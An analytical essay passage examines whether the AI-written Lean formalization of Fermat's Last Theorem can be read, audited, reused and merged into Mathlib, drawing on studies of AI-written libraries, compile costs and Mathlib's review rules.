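The `IsModular` definitions are short, and anyone used to Mathlib will recognise the style. For comparison, here is Mathlib's own definition of Fermat's Last Theorem, also in three parts, with its descriptions slightly shortened:

```lean
/-- Fermat's Last Theorem over a given semiring with a specific exponent. -/
def FermatLastTheoremWith (R : Type*) [Semiring R] (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
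  ∀ a b c : R, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

/-- Fermat's Last Theorem over the naturals for a given exponent. -/
def FermatLastTheoremFor (n : ℕ) : Prop := FermatLastTheoremWith ℕ n

/-- Fermat's Last Theorem: no nontrivial natural solution when `n ≥ 3`. -/
def FermatLastTheorem : Prop := ∀ n ≥ 3, FermatLastTheoremFor n
```

The first Mathlib definition is more general than the theorem needs, since it applies to any semiring, meaning any system with suitable addition and multiplication. Each Mathlib definition comes with a sentence in English, as the library's rules require. The Fermat code has almost no such sentences, so I would not expect a newcomer to learn from the source alone that `apOfModel` is a trace.

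A longer chain of definitions also takes longer to check. Mathlib supplies `WeierstrassCurve`, `CuspForm` and `Gamma0`, which many people have already used and reviewed. `apOfModel` and `IsGoodPrimeFor` appear to be the agents' own, so a careful reader has to check those definitions too. If `apOfModel` left out the point at infinity, for example, every trace would be wrong by one. That mistake would probably have made later theorems impossible to prove, but a subtler one might not have.

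### How much the audit establishes

Asher did the audit with AI agents in two passes. In the first, an agent compared a selected part of a paper with the Lean source and reported where they matched and differed. In the second, another agent checked this report against the paper and the code, looking for false mismatches and relevant declarations the first agent had missed. The published examples include corrections from the second pass, so the first pass alone was not reliable.

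All the comparisons use revision `aa2d8b3` of the repository and give the page and number of each result in the paper. A sceptical reader can therefore look at the same lines of code the agents did, even after Anthropic changes the repository.

None of the differences Asher investigated was a mathematical error in the code or the papers. Some came from restricting a theorem to Frey curves, and some from using a different definition. In other places the code hides a construction behind a list of properties, so a reader who wants to know how it works has to look elsewhere. A few correspondences remain unresolved.

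This is reassuring about the parts the agents compared, but the audit covered only a selection, and both passes relied on AI agents, which can misread a definition in the same way. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also used language models to judge whether an agent's formalization of a textbook matched the book's meaning. I think this is the right way to find suspicious statements among 29,511, provided a number theorist then reads the ones that matter.

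Like Anthropic's proof, OpenAI's ten-proofs repository lacked human review. According to Kallel and El Louadi, OpenAI's own records list the whole development as reviewed by agents, with no human specialist checking that the statements meant what they should. They contrast this with a case where five named mathematicians wrote a digested version of the argument within a day and set it in the context of earlier work. People had written such accounts for Fermat's Last Theorem decades before the code existed, so the code is much easier to relate to earlier work than a formal proof of something new.

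### Restricted theorems

Anthropic states that the code proves its deep theorems "in the special cases the argument needs". A restricted theorem in this sense is a correct theorem with stronger assumptions or a weaker conclusion than the famous one. The gap can be large:

| Theorem | General form, roughly | Its use in the Fermat proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur | The rational points of finite order on an elliptic curve over the rationals form one of 15 groups | The Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible |
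| Langlands–Tunnell | Every odd, irreducible two-dimensional complex Galois representation with a solvable group of symmetries comes from a modular form | An irreducible mod 3 representation comes from a modular form |
| Wiles, Taylor–Wiles | Every semistable elliptic curve over the rationals is modular | The Frey curve is modular |
| Ribet | One can remove a prime from the level of any irreducible modular representation that meets a condition at that prime | The Frey curve's representation comes from a form of level 2 |

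A curve is semistable if it degenerates only in the mildest way, as the Frey curve does. The versions in the code may be more general than those in the last column. For example, the 3–5 switch uses a second elliptic curve, so the results about the prime 3 must cover more than Frey curves.

In a message on the last night of the run, an agent called the lifting result "the minimal R = T theorem". "Minimal" normally means that an extension of the representation may not be more complicated than the original at any prime. Wiles's general result also allows extensions that are more complicated at some primes, and someone who needed those could not rely on the minimal theorem alone.

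Theorems about Frey packages are the most restricted. A `FreyPackage` bundles a supposed counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem with its prime exponent. Since Fermat's Last Theorem is true, there are no Frey packages, and any statement about every Frey package is true because there is nothing to check. Such statements were useful during the proof, when nobody had yet formally ruled out a counterexample, but they don't apply to any elliptic curve that exists.

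`IsModular` doesn't have this problem, since it applies to any elliptic curve over the rationals. But a paper that cited the repository as a formal proof of "Ribet's theorem" could claim far more than Lean checked. Anyone citing one of the famous results should first read its Lean statement and its entry in `PROOF-PATH.md`, which records how strong a version the code proves.

### Following a proof line by line

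Lean proofs are hard to read as plain text, whoever writes them. For example, the proof `by unfold twice; omega` shows that `twice n = 2 * n`, but a reader learns only that `omega`, a command for whole-number arithmetic, completed the proof. People normally read Lean in an editor that displays what remains to be proved after each command. Buzzard reports on Xena that Lean was sluggish when he jumped between files in this repository, even though he had access to a machine with 500 GB of memory.

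The generated preambles also make the proof harder to read, because they make the effect of `simp` vary from file to file. An experienced Lean user can often guess what `simp` does in a Mathlib proof, but not in these files.

The meaning of a short name also depends on the file. On the ninth day, an agent got a series of "Ambiguous term" errors because Mathlib uses `Gamma` both for a function and for a family of groups, and the file had made both available under the short name. The agent fixed the errors by using the notation Γ(N) or the full name. Lean rejects an ambiguous name, but a person reading a short name has to check the top of the file to see what it refers to.

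Names like `IsModular` and `ModularRepOfLevel` are clear, but `CerednikDrinfeld_OmegaOrdAt` means something only to a specialist. With 533,000 helper lemmas, many names are bound to be uninformative. In Anthropic's excerpts, the agents also use private terms, calling statements N1, P2 or WM2 and difficult steps "walls".

Comments could have explained much of this, but Anthropic removed the agents' notes before release. One published excerpt shows the kind of explanation readers lost. On the seventh day, an agent planning the proof of a statement about two Galois representations with matching traces wondered why the statement assumed that p is not 2. It worked out that for a two-dimensional representation the traces alone are enough when p is greater than 2, but that p = 2 also requires the determinants. The code includes the assumption as a hypothesis called `hp2` but doesn't explain it.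 A number theorist could reconstruct the reason, but would have to do the same for thousands of other hypotheses.

The longest proofs would be very hard to read even with comments. The 7,300-line proof from the tenth day is longer than many entire Lean projects. Lean users had complained about long proofs before. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, invited comments on an AI-written formalization of a strong form of the prime number theorem, and Matthew Ballard wrote in one of the first replies, "Those are some monster proof bodies."

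*Lean Census* measured the difference in four AI-written libraries. It leaves out the Fermat code, which would have been expensive to build and analyse, so its figures are only a guide:

| | Human-written libraries | AI-written libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a proof, in tokens | 10 to 17 | 22 to 49 |
| Median length of a statement, in tokens | 31 to 35 | 44 to 49 |
| Facts proved inside a proof, per theorem | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 |

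A token here is a single word or symbol of Lean. The last row counts inline steps such as `have`, which a reader has to keep track of while following the main argument. In Atlas, the most extreme library, nearly one theorem in five has at least five such steps, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in Mathlib.

AI authorship may not be the only cause of the dense proofs. Mathlib's contributors keep an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library, and these have 0.89 inline facts per theorem, about as many as the less dense AI-written libraries. People, too, seem to write denser proofs when they want to reach one result and don't expect others to build on it. The Fermat run had the same kind of goal.

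The Fermat agents did at least state many facts as separate helper lemmas. That should make a long file easier to read than one unbroken proof, since a reader can read a lemma's statement and skip its proof. Many of the lemmas are fairly short, so a Lean user who knows the mathematics should be able to understand most of them individually. It is much harder to see why a file needs fifty of them in that order when it has no comments.

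### Web pages, a walk-through and tutorials

Buzzard recommends exploring the repository through the HTML pages that Anthropic supplied, which he found easier than the code. They open in a browser, so a reader who only wants to look around doesn't have to wait for Lean to load thousands of files.

Anthropic also provides a written walk-through of the proof and a graph of its main milestones. The plain-language descriptions on Prove2Me's cards would help human readers too, but an agent's description can be wrong, just as its choice of name can, because Lean checks the formal statement and not the English.

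Other people have started writing their own explanations. In the thread started by jlebar, the commenter fspeech links to `flt_for_human`, a set of tutorials whose first instalment explains which simplifying assumptions one may make about a Frey package. The commenter thinks AI agents would struggle to write such tutorials without the formal proof as an outline. If that is right, the code may be most useful to readers indirectly, as a reference for an AI explaining the argument and a way for a person to check the explanation.

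Anthropic says a formal proof should not replace one that people can understand. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) describes a more ambitious hope for Lean, that every correct theorem might one day have a machine-checkable proof that is also readable. Part of the appeal is that formal proofs bring out "invisible mathematics", the assumptions and abuses of notation that papers leave unstated. The Fermat code must contain a great deal of this, since Lean would not have accepted the proof otherwise, but somebody still has to find and describe it.

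### The Imperial project's explorable document

Buzzard writes on Xena that the explorable document may matter most of everything he promised his funder. He guesses that Anthropic is unlikely to produce one, because it will feel that its job is done. Anthropic also formalized the older route, so annotating its code would not produce the document he has in mind. *Calabi-Yau at 50* also reports his view that the difference in route leaves work to do.

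The project's blueprint sets out the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and the Lean code follows that prose. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* compares explaining the proof to Lean with explaining it to Diophantus, who would first have to hear about zero and negative numbers. According to Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem*, Taylor constructed the proof with Buzzard's advice on what would be easy or hard in Lean. So people decided how to divide the argument, and explained it, before anyone formalized it. In the Fermat run, agents made most of those decisions as they went, and any explanations they wrote in the code are gone.

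The Imperial document is unfinished, and the project assumes Mazur's theorem, so a reader who wants to see Mazur's argument worked out from the axioms still has to read Anthropic's code. The exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor is still the best thing to read on the older route, and the reader can consult the HTML pages alongside it to see exactly what Lean checked at a given point.

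## Whether other projects can build on it and keep it working

Someone who wants one theorem from the code doesn't have to follow the whole proof. Suppose a number theorist is formalizing a paper in Lean and needs a fact about Néron models that Mathlib doesn't have. They have to find the theorem, check that it is strong enough, match its definitions to Mathlib's, and import and compile it. Somebody then has to keep it compiling as Lean and Mathlib change. Each step can fail, and importing and compiling the theorem and then maintaining it take a lot of resources.

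### What the code has that Mathlib lacks

Claude's assessment of its own proof, which Anthropic published, lists the theory that the agents built because Mathlib did not have it:

| Object | What it is, roughly |
|---|---|
| Hecke algebras | Rings of operators that act on modular forms |
| Galois representations of eigenforms | Records of how the symmetries of algebraic numbers act on objects built from a modular form |
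| Modular curves and their Jacobians | Curves whose points stand for elliptic curves with extra structure, and the groups built from those curves |
| Néron models | The best way to extend an elliptic curve, or a higher-dimensional version of one, so that it makes sense modulo a prime |
| Finite flat group schemes | Finite groups given by equations that still behave well modulo a prime |
| Tate curves | A description of a degenerating elliptic curve by a single p-adic number |
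| Deformation rings with Taylor–Wiles patching | The ring R of the R = T step, and the method for comparing it with T |

The agents also proved general theorems. On the first day, for example, they proved the Frobenius density theorem, which describes how often primes factor in a given way in a larger number system. They needed it to find the special primes in the Taylor–Wiles argument.

Number theorists use most of these objects constantly, so the list should interest many people who don't need Fermat's Last Theorem. But the agents only had a reason to develop each theory as far as their proof required. The list shows that the code contains Néron models, for example, but not which theorems it proves about them.

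### Finding a theorem and checking its strength

The HTML pages are the easiest place to start, and `PROOF-PATH.md` covers the famous theorems. For less famous ones, the best guide is probably the plain-language description on each Prove2Me card. Anthropic says these descriptions helped the agents search for and reuse one another's results. The helper lemmas have no descriptions. A user can search the source text for a word like `Neron`, but will miss lemmas with uninformative names.

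A user who finds a theorem about Néron models has to check what it covers. It might apply to every abelian variety (the higher-dimensional version of an elliptic curve) or only to the Jacobians that the agents needed. The famous theorems in the code are restricted versions, and lesser-known ones may have restrictions that the documentation doesn't mention.

A formal statement can also be true but too weak to build on. Lu and colleagues, whose agents formalized a component of MIP\*=RE, describe a lemma that should turn an approximate quantum measurement into an exact one close to it. In an early Lean version, a trivial measurement on an unrelated space was enough to satisfy the statement. The proof compiled, but the result was too weak for the next stage of the argument.

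Each theorem in the Fermat tree had to be strong enough for the proofs that import it, but it may still be too weak for a user with a different purpose.

### Matching its definitions to Mathlib's

Reusing a theorem about Hecke algebras may require extra work, because authors differ over which operators to include in a Hecke algebra and which numbers to allow as coefficients. If a project made different choices from the agents', somebody has to prove in Lean how the two rings are related before applying a theorem about one to the other. The missing link between `IsModular` and the geometric definition of modularity is a similar problem.

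Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, studied how well an AI agent chooses definitions. They wrote the Lean statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result that says certain cohomology groups are zero, and gave Claude Code the proof from a standard textbook to follow. Claude Code produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines in nine days of work. One of the two researchers, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, spent a week reviewing the code as a possible library. Agents spent another two weeks responding to the review, and the same expert then reviewed the revised code.

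The agent wrote 62 definitions of its own, and the expert judged that only one was done properly. That definition, `TopCat.closedIncl`, fills a natural gap, because Mathlib had the same construction for open sets but not for closed ones. The agent probably copied the surrounding lemmas from the open case.

Some of the other 61 are merely pointless, such as a definition that abbreviates "n is less than the dimension of X". Others cause problems. For example, the agent defined the height of an irreducible closed set to be Mathlib's `Order.height`, but it used the keyword `def`, which makes Lean treat the new name as a new object. Mathlib's theorems about `Order.height` then don't apply until the user unfolds the definition. The keyword `abbrev` would have avoided this.

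A worse case is `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, which is equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections` and is unrelated to most of the words in its name. If someone proves that the duplicate has extra structure, Lean may not recognise it as the structure Mathlib gives `sheafSections`. A user can then replace one name with the other and still get an error. Ilin and Nugent count such errors among the most confusing in Lean.

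Definitions did not noticeably improve after the review. The agents did much better with precise requests. Several theorems were stated only for short exact sequences (a basic tool for relating three objects) from a particular construction, although they hold for all short exact sequences, and the agents generalized them without trouble. Elsewhere the agents had proved only "if x = 0 then y = 0" because that was all they needed, and after the review they proved x = y. But when the reviewer asked the agents to look for further generalizations themselves, they found almost none.

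The expert's broader request, for an interface to sheaf cohomology, had mixed results. Such an interface is a small set of lemmas that lets later proofs use cohomology without unfolding its definition. The agents put the relevant facts in one file, which made the later proofs much cleaner. But they added a lemma whenever a proof needed one, so the file grew to almost 800 lines of mostly very specific results. They did better with dimension, which is a simpler notion.

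This is one small project, and one of its authors was the reviewer. The models were also older than the one that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. A newer model may choose better definitions, but the Fermat agents, like the agent in this study, had an incentive to finish the proof. They checked whether one another's statements were true, but nothing Anthropic published suggests that they checked whether a definition would suit other projects.

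### Importing and compiling

A Lean project uses one version of Lean and one version of Mathlib throughout. Prove2Me therefore offers several environments, each fixed to particular versions and, according to Chen and colleagues, fully isolated from the others. This lets anyone reproduce a result in the environment it came from, but a project on a different version can't simply import it.

The released Fermat code appears to use Lean 4.33. The libraries in *Lean Census*, a November 2026 study, used versions 4.34 to 4.36. A user whose project had kept up with Mathlib would already have needed to update the Fermat code or downgrade their own project before using the two together.

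Names can also clash. If the files adapted from the Imperial project still use their original names, Lean will not load them together with the originals. A project could not then easily depend on both Anthropic's code and Imperial's, which would mostly affect number theorists, since they are the most likely to want both.

According to Claude, a clean build, which compiles every file from scratch, takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory. That is about 563 core-hours. A 16-core desktop would need at least 35 hours, even if it had enough memory and kept every core busy.

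Buzzard compiled the code on a similar machine and reports on Xena that it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib. The code has five to six times as many lines as Mathlib, so each line takes about three and a half times as long to compile on average.

Most Mathlib users never compile the library, because they can download compiled files from the project. Compiled files for the Fermat code would spare its users the wait too, as long as they used the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib that the files were compiled with.

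A user who wants one theorem doesn't need to build the whole project, because Lean's build tool compiles only the requested file and the files it depends on. That may be a small job for an elementary fact, but a theorem like modularity lifting could require compiling a large part of the project.

The user can put this off by copying the theorem's statement into their own project with `sorry` in place of the proof, as the agents did on Prove2Me, and importing the real proof only when everything else works. They would still need the statement's definitions from the start.

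### Heartbeat limits

Part of the reason for the slow build is that the agents let Lean work very hard on some proofs. Lean measures the work it does on each command in heartbeats, which count memory allocations instead of seconds, so that the result doesn't depend on the speed of the machine. By default it gives up after 200,000. An author can raise the limit for one theorem or for the rest of a file:

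```lean
-- twice the default, for the next theorem only
set_option maxHeartbeats 400000 in
theorem twice_eq (n : ℕ) : twice n = 2 * n := by rw [twice, two_mul]

-- 2,000 times the default, for everything below this line
set_option maxHeartbeats 400000000
```

Claude reports that the Fermat project's general limit is four million heartbeats, 20 times Lean's default. About 11,700 files also set their own limits, some as high as 2,000 times the default and some with no limit at all. If these are all proof files, they make up 40% of the project's proof files. The matching version of Mathlib has five lines that set their own limits, and each applies to a single declaration.

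A file with a high limit isn't necessarily slow, since an agent may have set the limit well above what the proof needed. But if a user copies such a proof into a project with the default limit, Lean may stop before finishing. Editing a proof with no limit is also awkward, because a small mistake can make Lean search for a very long time instead of reporting an error.

Ilin and Nugent's agent also kept changing its limits, between 200,000 and 12.8 million heartbeats, and after several days the project still did not compile reliably. One of them then told it to make everything compile at the default limit. Removing the higher limits raised the number of unproved gaps from 3 to 24, and the agent closed them mainly by splitting long proofs into named lemmas. Ilin and Nugent concluded that proofs requiring too much computation to check usually need to be broken up.

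The same treatment would probably help the Fermat code by making the files faster to compile and giving readers more intermediate statements. But it would be a much larger job, covering 11,700 files instead of one project of about 5,000 lines.

### Keeping it compiling

A later version of Lean or Mathlib can break a proof that currently compiles. If Mathlib's contributors renamed `two_mul`, for example, every proof containing `rw [two_mul]` would eventually stop working. Adding a new simp lemma can also break existing proofs.

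The Fermat code has already been through one toolchain bump, from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 with the matching versions of Mathlib. Claude gives these figures:

| | Proof files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21,891 | 74% |
| Changed | 7,620 | 26% |
| Changed by individual repair | 5,672 | 19% |

The other 1,948 changed files presumably needed only an edit that a script could make everywhere. Three-quarters of the files needed no changes, which is better than one might expect from code written without maintenance in mind. But the upgrade covered only three versions of Lean, so it averaged about 1,900 individual repairs per version, and Lean has been releasing new versions roughly once a month. The number of repairs per version could fall if these repairs made the proofs less likely to break, but one upgrade is too little evidence to tell.

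The generated preambles may help less with Mathlib updates than they did during the run. They switch off instances and simp lemmas by name, so they don't switch off simp lemmas added to Mathlib later. A line such as `attribute [-simp] twice_eq` also causes an error if a new version removes `twice_eq` or stops marking it for `simp`.

A contributor who changes a Mathlib definition must repair whatever breaks elsewhere in the library before reviewers will merge the change. The contributor doesn't have to repair outside projects, so their maintainers must find and fix what broke later.

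AI agents could do much of this work. The Fermat proof's update to a newer Mathlib was complete by the time Claude described it, about two weeks after the run ended. In AINTLIB, a number theory library that Claude agents maintain, the agents update every project to the latest Mathlib daily. Small, frequent updates make it easier to tell which change broke a proof. Because the projects share one version of Mathlib, any of them can import results from any other.

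Daily updates would take much more computing time for the Fermat code. Each new version of Mathlib requires recompiling it, which takes 563 core-hours even if nothing breaks. A user could instead freeze the code at Lean 4.33, where it should compile indefinitely. That is enough for rechecking Fermat's Last Theorem, but the user's project couldn't use later additions to Mathlib and would keep old bugs such as the `native_decide` fault.

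### How AI-written libraries differ from human-written ones

*Lean Census* found denser proofs in AI-written libraries and measured features that affect reuse. It did not include the Fermat repository, so its results are only indirect evidence about that code.

The study compares six libraries with Mathlib. People review every contribution to two of them, CSLib (computer science) and PhysLib (physics). AI systems wrote the other four, with little or no line-by-line review. The researchers built each library with its own version of Lean and measured only the declarations its authors wrote, not those Lean generates. They also treated Mathlib's 26 subject areas as separate libraries to see how much human-written code varies.

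| Library | Written by | Facts proved inside a proof, per theorem | Text used once | Instances | Private declarations | Theorems with three or more explicit arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 23% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 36% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 24% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 43% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 31% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 2.7% | 17.2% | 54% |
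| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 44% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 0.8% | 18.7% | 44% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 1.2% | 37.1% | 47% |

Each column is relevant to reuse. Other proofs can't use facts proved inside a proof, and other files can't use private declarations. Instances let general theorems apply automatically, so users of a library with few instances have to do more by hand. Explicit arguments are the ones a user has to write out when applying a theorem. "Text used once" is the share of the code that belongs to declarations used by exactly one other declaration.

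The fairest comparison is between CSLib and CSLib Frontier, because they cover the same subject. The median proof has 12 tokens in CSLib and 34 in CSLib Frontier, but the two libraries differ in size and purpose as well as authorship.

The results are less clear-cut for the share of text in lemmas used only once. PhysLib has a higher share than two of the AI-written libraries, so only Atlas and CSLib Frontier stand out, each with at least half of its text in such lemmas. The agents divided their proofs into steps, but other proofs could not share most of those steps.

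A project's purpose may explain part of the pattern, since Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs has as many inline facts per theorem as Tau Ceti. In the last three columns, however, the archive resembles the human-written libraries, with 6.4% instances, 3.3% private declarations and 19% of theorems with three or more explicit arguments.

The researchers did not control for mathematical subject, and areas within Mathlib differ by a factor of 17 in inline facts. They also did not test whether the measures improve when someone cleans up a library. Mathlib has had years of cleanup, while the other six libraries are younger.

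AI agents wrote the Fermat code as a one-off proof, and both facts suggest that its results will be like those of the AI-written libraries. Its helper lemmas, about 95% of its named results, were in effect private during the run. An outside user may be able to import the proof file that contains a useful lemma, but will have to load everything else in that file as well.

### Evidence from actual reuse

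Buzzard's view of the Fermat code sounds more optimistic. Anthropic quotes him as saying that such AI-written formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon". His next words are "the proof is multi-layered", so he may mean that the layers within the proof support one another. There is good evidence that they do. On the tenth day, for instance, an agent expected a fairly large job until a reviewer pointed out that the result followed in a few lines from two lemmas already proved and some work from that afternoon.

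If this is what Buzzard meant, his remark is compatible with Ilin and Nugent's findings. The Fermat agents all worked in one environment and could write whatever connecting lemmas they needed, whereas outside projects have their own definitions and versions. Anthropic also published the remark on the day it released the code, so Buzzard can't have based it on experience of outside projects using the code.

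The formalization of MIP\*=RE is better evidence that people can build on machine-written Lean. Lu and colleagues formalized the first component as a library, then imported it into a second project on another part of the theorem, the quantum Pauli basis test. Agents finished the second project in 298.5 hours of working time, adding 118,732 lines. Thomas Vidick, one of the mathematicians who proved MIP\*=RE, has since used the first library to complete a formal proof of the whole theorem.

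While working on the second project, Lu and colleagues also strengthened the main theorem of the first by combining the error bounds at the end more efficiently, without changing the long inductive argument. Such a local improvement is possible only if the proof is divided into sensible parts.

The first library differs from the Fermat code in ways that probably made this easier. It is about 1% as large. Agents submitted their work through pull requests, and reviewers left 21,651 comments and reports, about a third of which concerned exposition or library design. People also checked the definitions behind the main theorem, down to Lean's basic concepts.

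The people who reused the library also knew the subject unusually well. Lu and colleagues wrote the second project themselves, and Vidick helped prove the original theorem. This case shows that machine-written code can support further work when its makers organise it as a library and experts check it, neither of which happened in the Fermat run.

### Automatic refactoring

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. If agents could refactor the Fermat proof into something more like a library, many of the difficulties above would shrink. Researchers have begun to build tools for this, but have tested them on much smaller proofs.

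One approach is to shorten proofs. ProofOptimizer, for example, trains language models with a reward for shorter proofs. Length is easy to measure, but a short proof can be just as hard to reuse as a long one. Ilin and Nugent had an agent repeatedly try to reduce the number of lines while keeping everything compiling. The agent found redundancy but could not determine whether the remaining definitions were the right ones.

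Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, aim at structure instead of length. Their system works in four phases:

1. It picks out fragments of a proof that might be useful on their own.
2. It designs more general lemmas to replace them.
3. It proves those lemmas.
4. It rewrites the original proof to use them.

A Claude agent does the work in Lean, and a second model, Gemini, advises on which fragments to choose and how to generalize them.

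One example used to test Proof-Refactor is a competition problem about compact sets of rational numbers, which are closed and bounded in a strong sense. The original proof picks points close to 0 that avoid certain compact sets. A simpler refactoring tool moved part of this argument into a lemma that still referred to 0 and the exact distances, so it would be of little use elsewhere. Proof-Refactor produced a general lemma, which states that every non-empty open set of rational numbers contains a point outside any given compact set. Proof-Refactor shortened the file from 86 lines to 52, while the simpler tool shortened it to 84.

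The researchers compared the two tools on 108 machine-written proofs. A language model scored each result for structure, quality of lemma statements, and other aspects of style:

| | Simpler tool | Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, 96 PutnamBench proofs | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Quality of lemma statements, same proofs | 3.46 | 4.14 |
| Words removed, same proofs | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Average score, 12 Putnam 2025 proofs | 3.96 | 4.27 |
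| Quality of lemma statements, same proofs | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Words removed, same proofs | 8.3% | 4.5% |

The largest improvement in both sets is in the lemma statements, which matter most for reuse. However, the scores come from a language model, and when people reviewed 28 of the problems, they agreed with its choice of the better version only 75% of the time. In another test, the full system won 39% of comparisons and lost 52%, but its average score was 0.31 higher, which suggests large gains on some proofs and small losses on more of them. Fu and colleagues describe this test as a comparison with the original proofs, but several of its figures exactly match those for the simpler tool, so it is not entirely clear which comparison they made.

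The bigger obstacle for Fermat is that Proof-Refactor works on one file at a time. The PutnamBench proofs have a median length of about 160 lines. The system can add declarations, but it can't change imports or reorganise a project, and much of the waste in the Fermat code comes from agents proving the same lemmas again in different files.

Current agents should be able to remove some of that repetition. Replacing 300 copies of a lemma with one shared version is a precise task with a clear end, and Ilin and Nugent's agents handled tasks like that well. The drawback is more recompiling whenever somebody changes the shared lemma. Choosing a good general definition of a Hecke algebra is much harder to automate, and an expert would still need to review the result. At Ilin and Nugent's pace of 5,000 lines a week, one person would need 50 years to review the whole repository, so it makes more sense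 to start with the few parts that other projects want to use.

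## Whether it can be merged into Mathlib or another shared library

The code could not be merged into Mathlib in its present form, and Anthropic has not asked for it to be. Claude's assessment in Anthropic's companion document quotes the project's README as saying that the code "is not meant for upstreaming as it stands". Upstreaming means moving code from a project into a library that the project depends on. The quotation comes from the internal documentation of August, and Anthropic later published a shorter README.

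### Testing the code against Mathlib's rules

The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* lets anyone propose a change, but the change must compile without `sorry`, pass automatic tests and win a maintainer's approval. It also asks whether people study the subject in mathematics departments and whether the maintainers know it well enough to look after the code. The number theory behind Fermat's Last Theorem passes easily, since Buzzard himself is a maintainer. The code does much worse on the other requirements:

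| Requirement | The Fermat code | What a fix would take |
|---|---|---|
| General statements | Proves the famous theorems in restricted versions | New proofs of the missing cases |
| One shared definition of each object | Uses many definitions that agents wrote for this proof | Decisions by experts, then rewriting |
| A doc string (a description in English) on every definition and major theorem | Has almost none | Writing them and checking that they are true |
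| Names that follow Mathlib's conventions | Has machine-made names for helper lemmas | Renaming |
| At most 1,500 lines per file | Has over 900 longer files, while Mathlib has 2 | Splitting files |
| Little use of special computing limits | Sets them in about 11,700 files | Breaking up slow proofs |
| Small, self-contained pull requests | Is a single tree of 29,511 theorems | Submitting it in pieces, from the bottom up |
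| A contributor who understands the code | Has no person who has read it all | Study by a specialist |

According to Claude, the code also breaks Mathlib's rules on line length and file headers.

Agents could fix the formatting problems fairly easily. A 7,300-line proof file would need to be split into at least five files, which is tedious but requires no new mathematics. Doc strings are harder, because a program can detect a missing description but not a false one. If an agent wrongly wrote that `IsModular` means "there is a map from a modular curve", every automatic test would still pass.

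The small `twice` example from earlier shows what the rules on generality and naming ask for. The original covered only natural numbers and had no descriptions. A version closer to Mathlib's style would be:

```lean
/-- `twice a` is the sum of `a` with itself. -/
def twice {R : Type*} [Add R] (a : R) : R := a + a

/-- Adding `a` to itself is the same as multiplying it by two. -/
theorem twice_eq_two_mul {R : Type*} [NonAssocSemiring R] (a : R) :
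    twice a = 2 * a := by rw [twice, two_mul]
```

The definition now works for anything one can add, the theorem covers real numbers and polynomials as well as natural numbers, and its name describes what it states. A reviewer would probably still reject it, because Mathlib already has the notation `2 * a` and the theorem `two_mul`. A second name for the same thing would only require more lemmas to connect the two.

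The agents' versions of Ribet's and Wiles's theorems have the same problems on a much larger scale. Generalizing `twice` took a few extra symbols, but a general version of Ribet's theorem needs proofs of cases that the agents never formalized. According to the project's internal notes on its limitations, none of these results "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". Claude adds that the code treats modularity and semistability as properties of a chosen equation. An elliptic curve has many equations, so a library needs these properties to be defined for the curve itself. `IsModular` partly deals with this, because any suitable equation will do.

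I think shortening the code would not be enough to get the proof into Mathlib. In the Hacker News thread started by jlebar, one commenter suggests that Anthropic refactor the proof until it is concise enough for Mathlib. Another replies that Mathlib needs the right abstractions more than short proofs, and that it had very little graph theory for a long time because people couldn't agree on how to define a graph. I agree with the second commenter. If such a simple definition caused a long delay, Mathlib's maintainers are unlikely to accept an unreviewed definition of a Hecke algebra just because the proofs that use it are short.

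### The rules on AI-written code

Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, but they must say which tools they used and how, partly because reviewers look for different mistakes in AI-written code. They must also understand everything an AI wrote and be able to vouch for all the code they submit. The Lean community warns that a contribution may otherwise have negative value, because it leaves the real work to the reviewers.

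The page also says that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin" and that meeting them requires writing Lean by hand. That judgement predates the Fermat run by five months and concerns weaker models. But Claude's assessment of the Fermat code identifies the same weaknesses in generality, integration with the rest of the library and ease of maintenance.

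Nobody can honestly claim to understand all 13 million lines, so the rule excludes the code as a whole. It would still allow a number theorist to submit the files about Tate curves after spending a month studying and rewriting them, provided they can answer a reviewer's questions.

Buzzard told The Next Web that reviewers are reluctant to look at AI-generated code because most such submissions are poor. If disclosing AI use means a longer wait, some contributors will be tempted to hide it, and reviewers will lose the information the disclosure rule is supposed to give them.

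### The review queue

Mathlib also has far more proposed changes than its reviewers can handle:

| Date | Open pull requests | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | just under 2,000 | Lean community |
| Mid-2026 | over 2,600 | Claude, citing Mathlib's contribution page |
| September 2026 | about 3,000 | The Next Web |

The figures are consistent with a backlog that grew by about half in a year. Some of these changes are unfinished and others need their authors to respond to comments, so not all of them are waiting for a reviewer. The Next Web reports that over 600, about a fifth of the total, are in active review.

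Anyone may review a pull request, so a number theorist who knows modular curves but has never contributed to Mathlib could save a maintainer a good deal of work. The Lean community encourages contributors to find their own reviewers. A group of experienced reviewers can then mark a change as ready, but only maintainers can approve it. *Scaling mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) reports 28 maintainers and 49 members of the reviewers' group in January 2025. About a third of recently merged changes had gone through the reviewers' group first.

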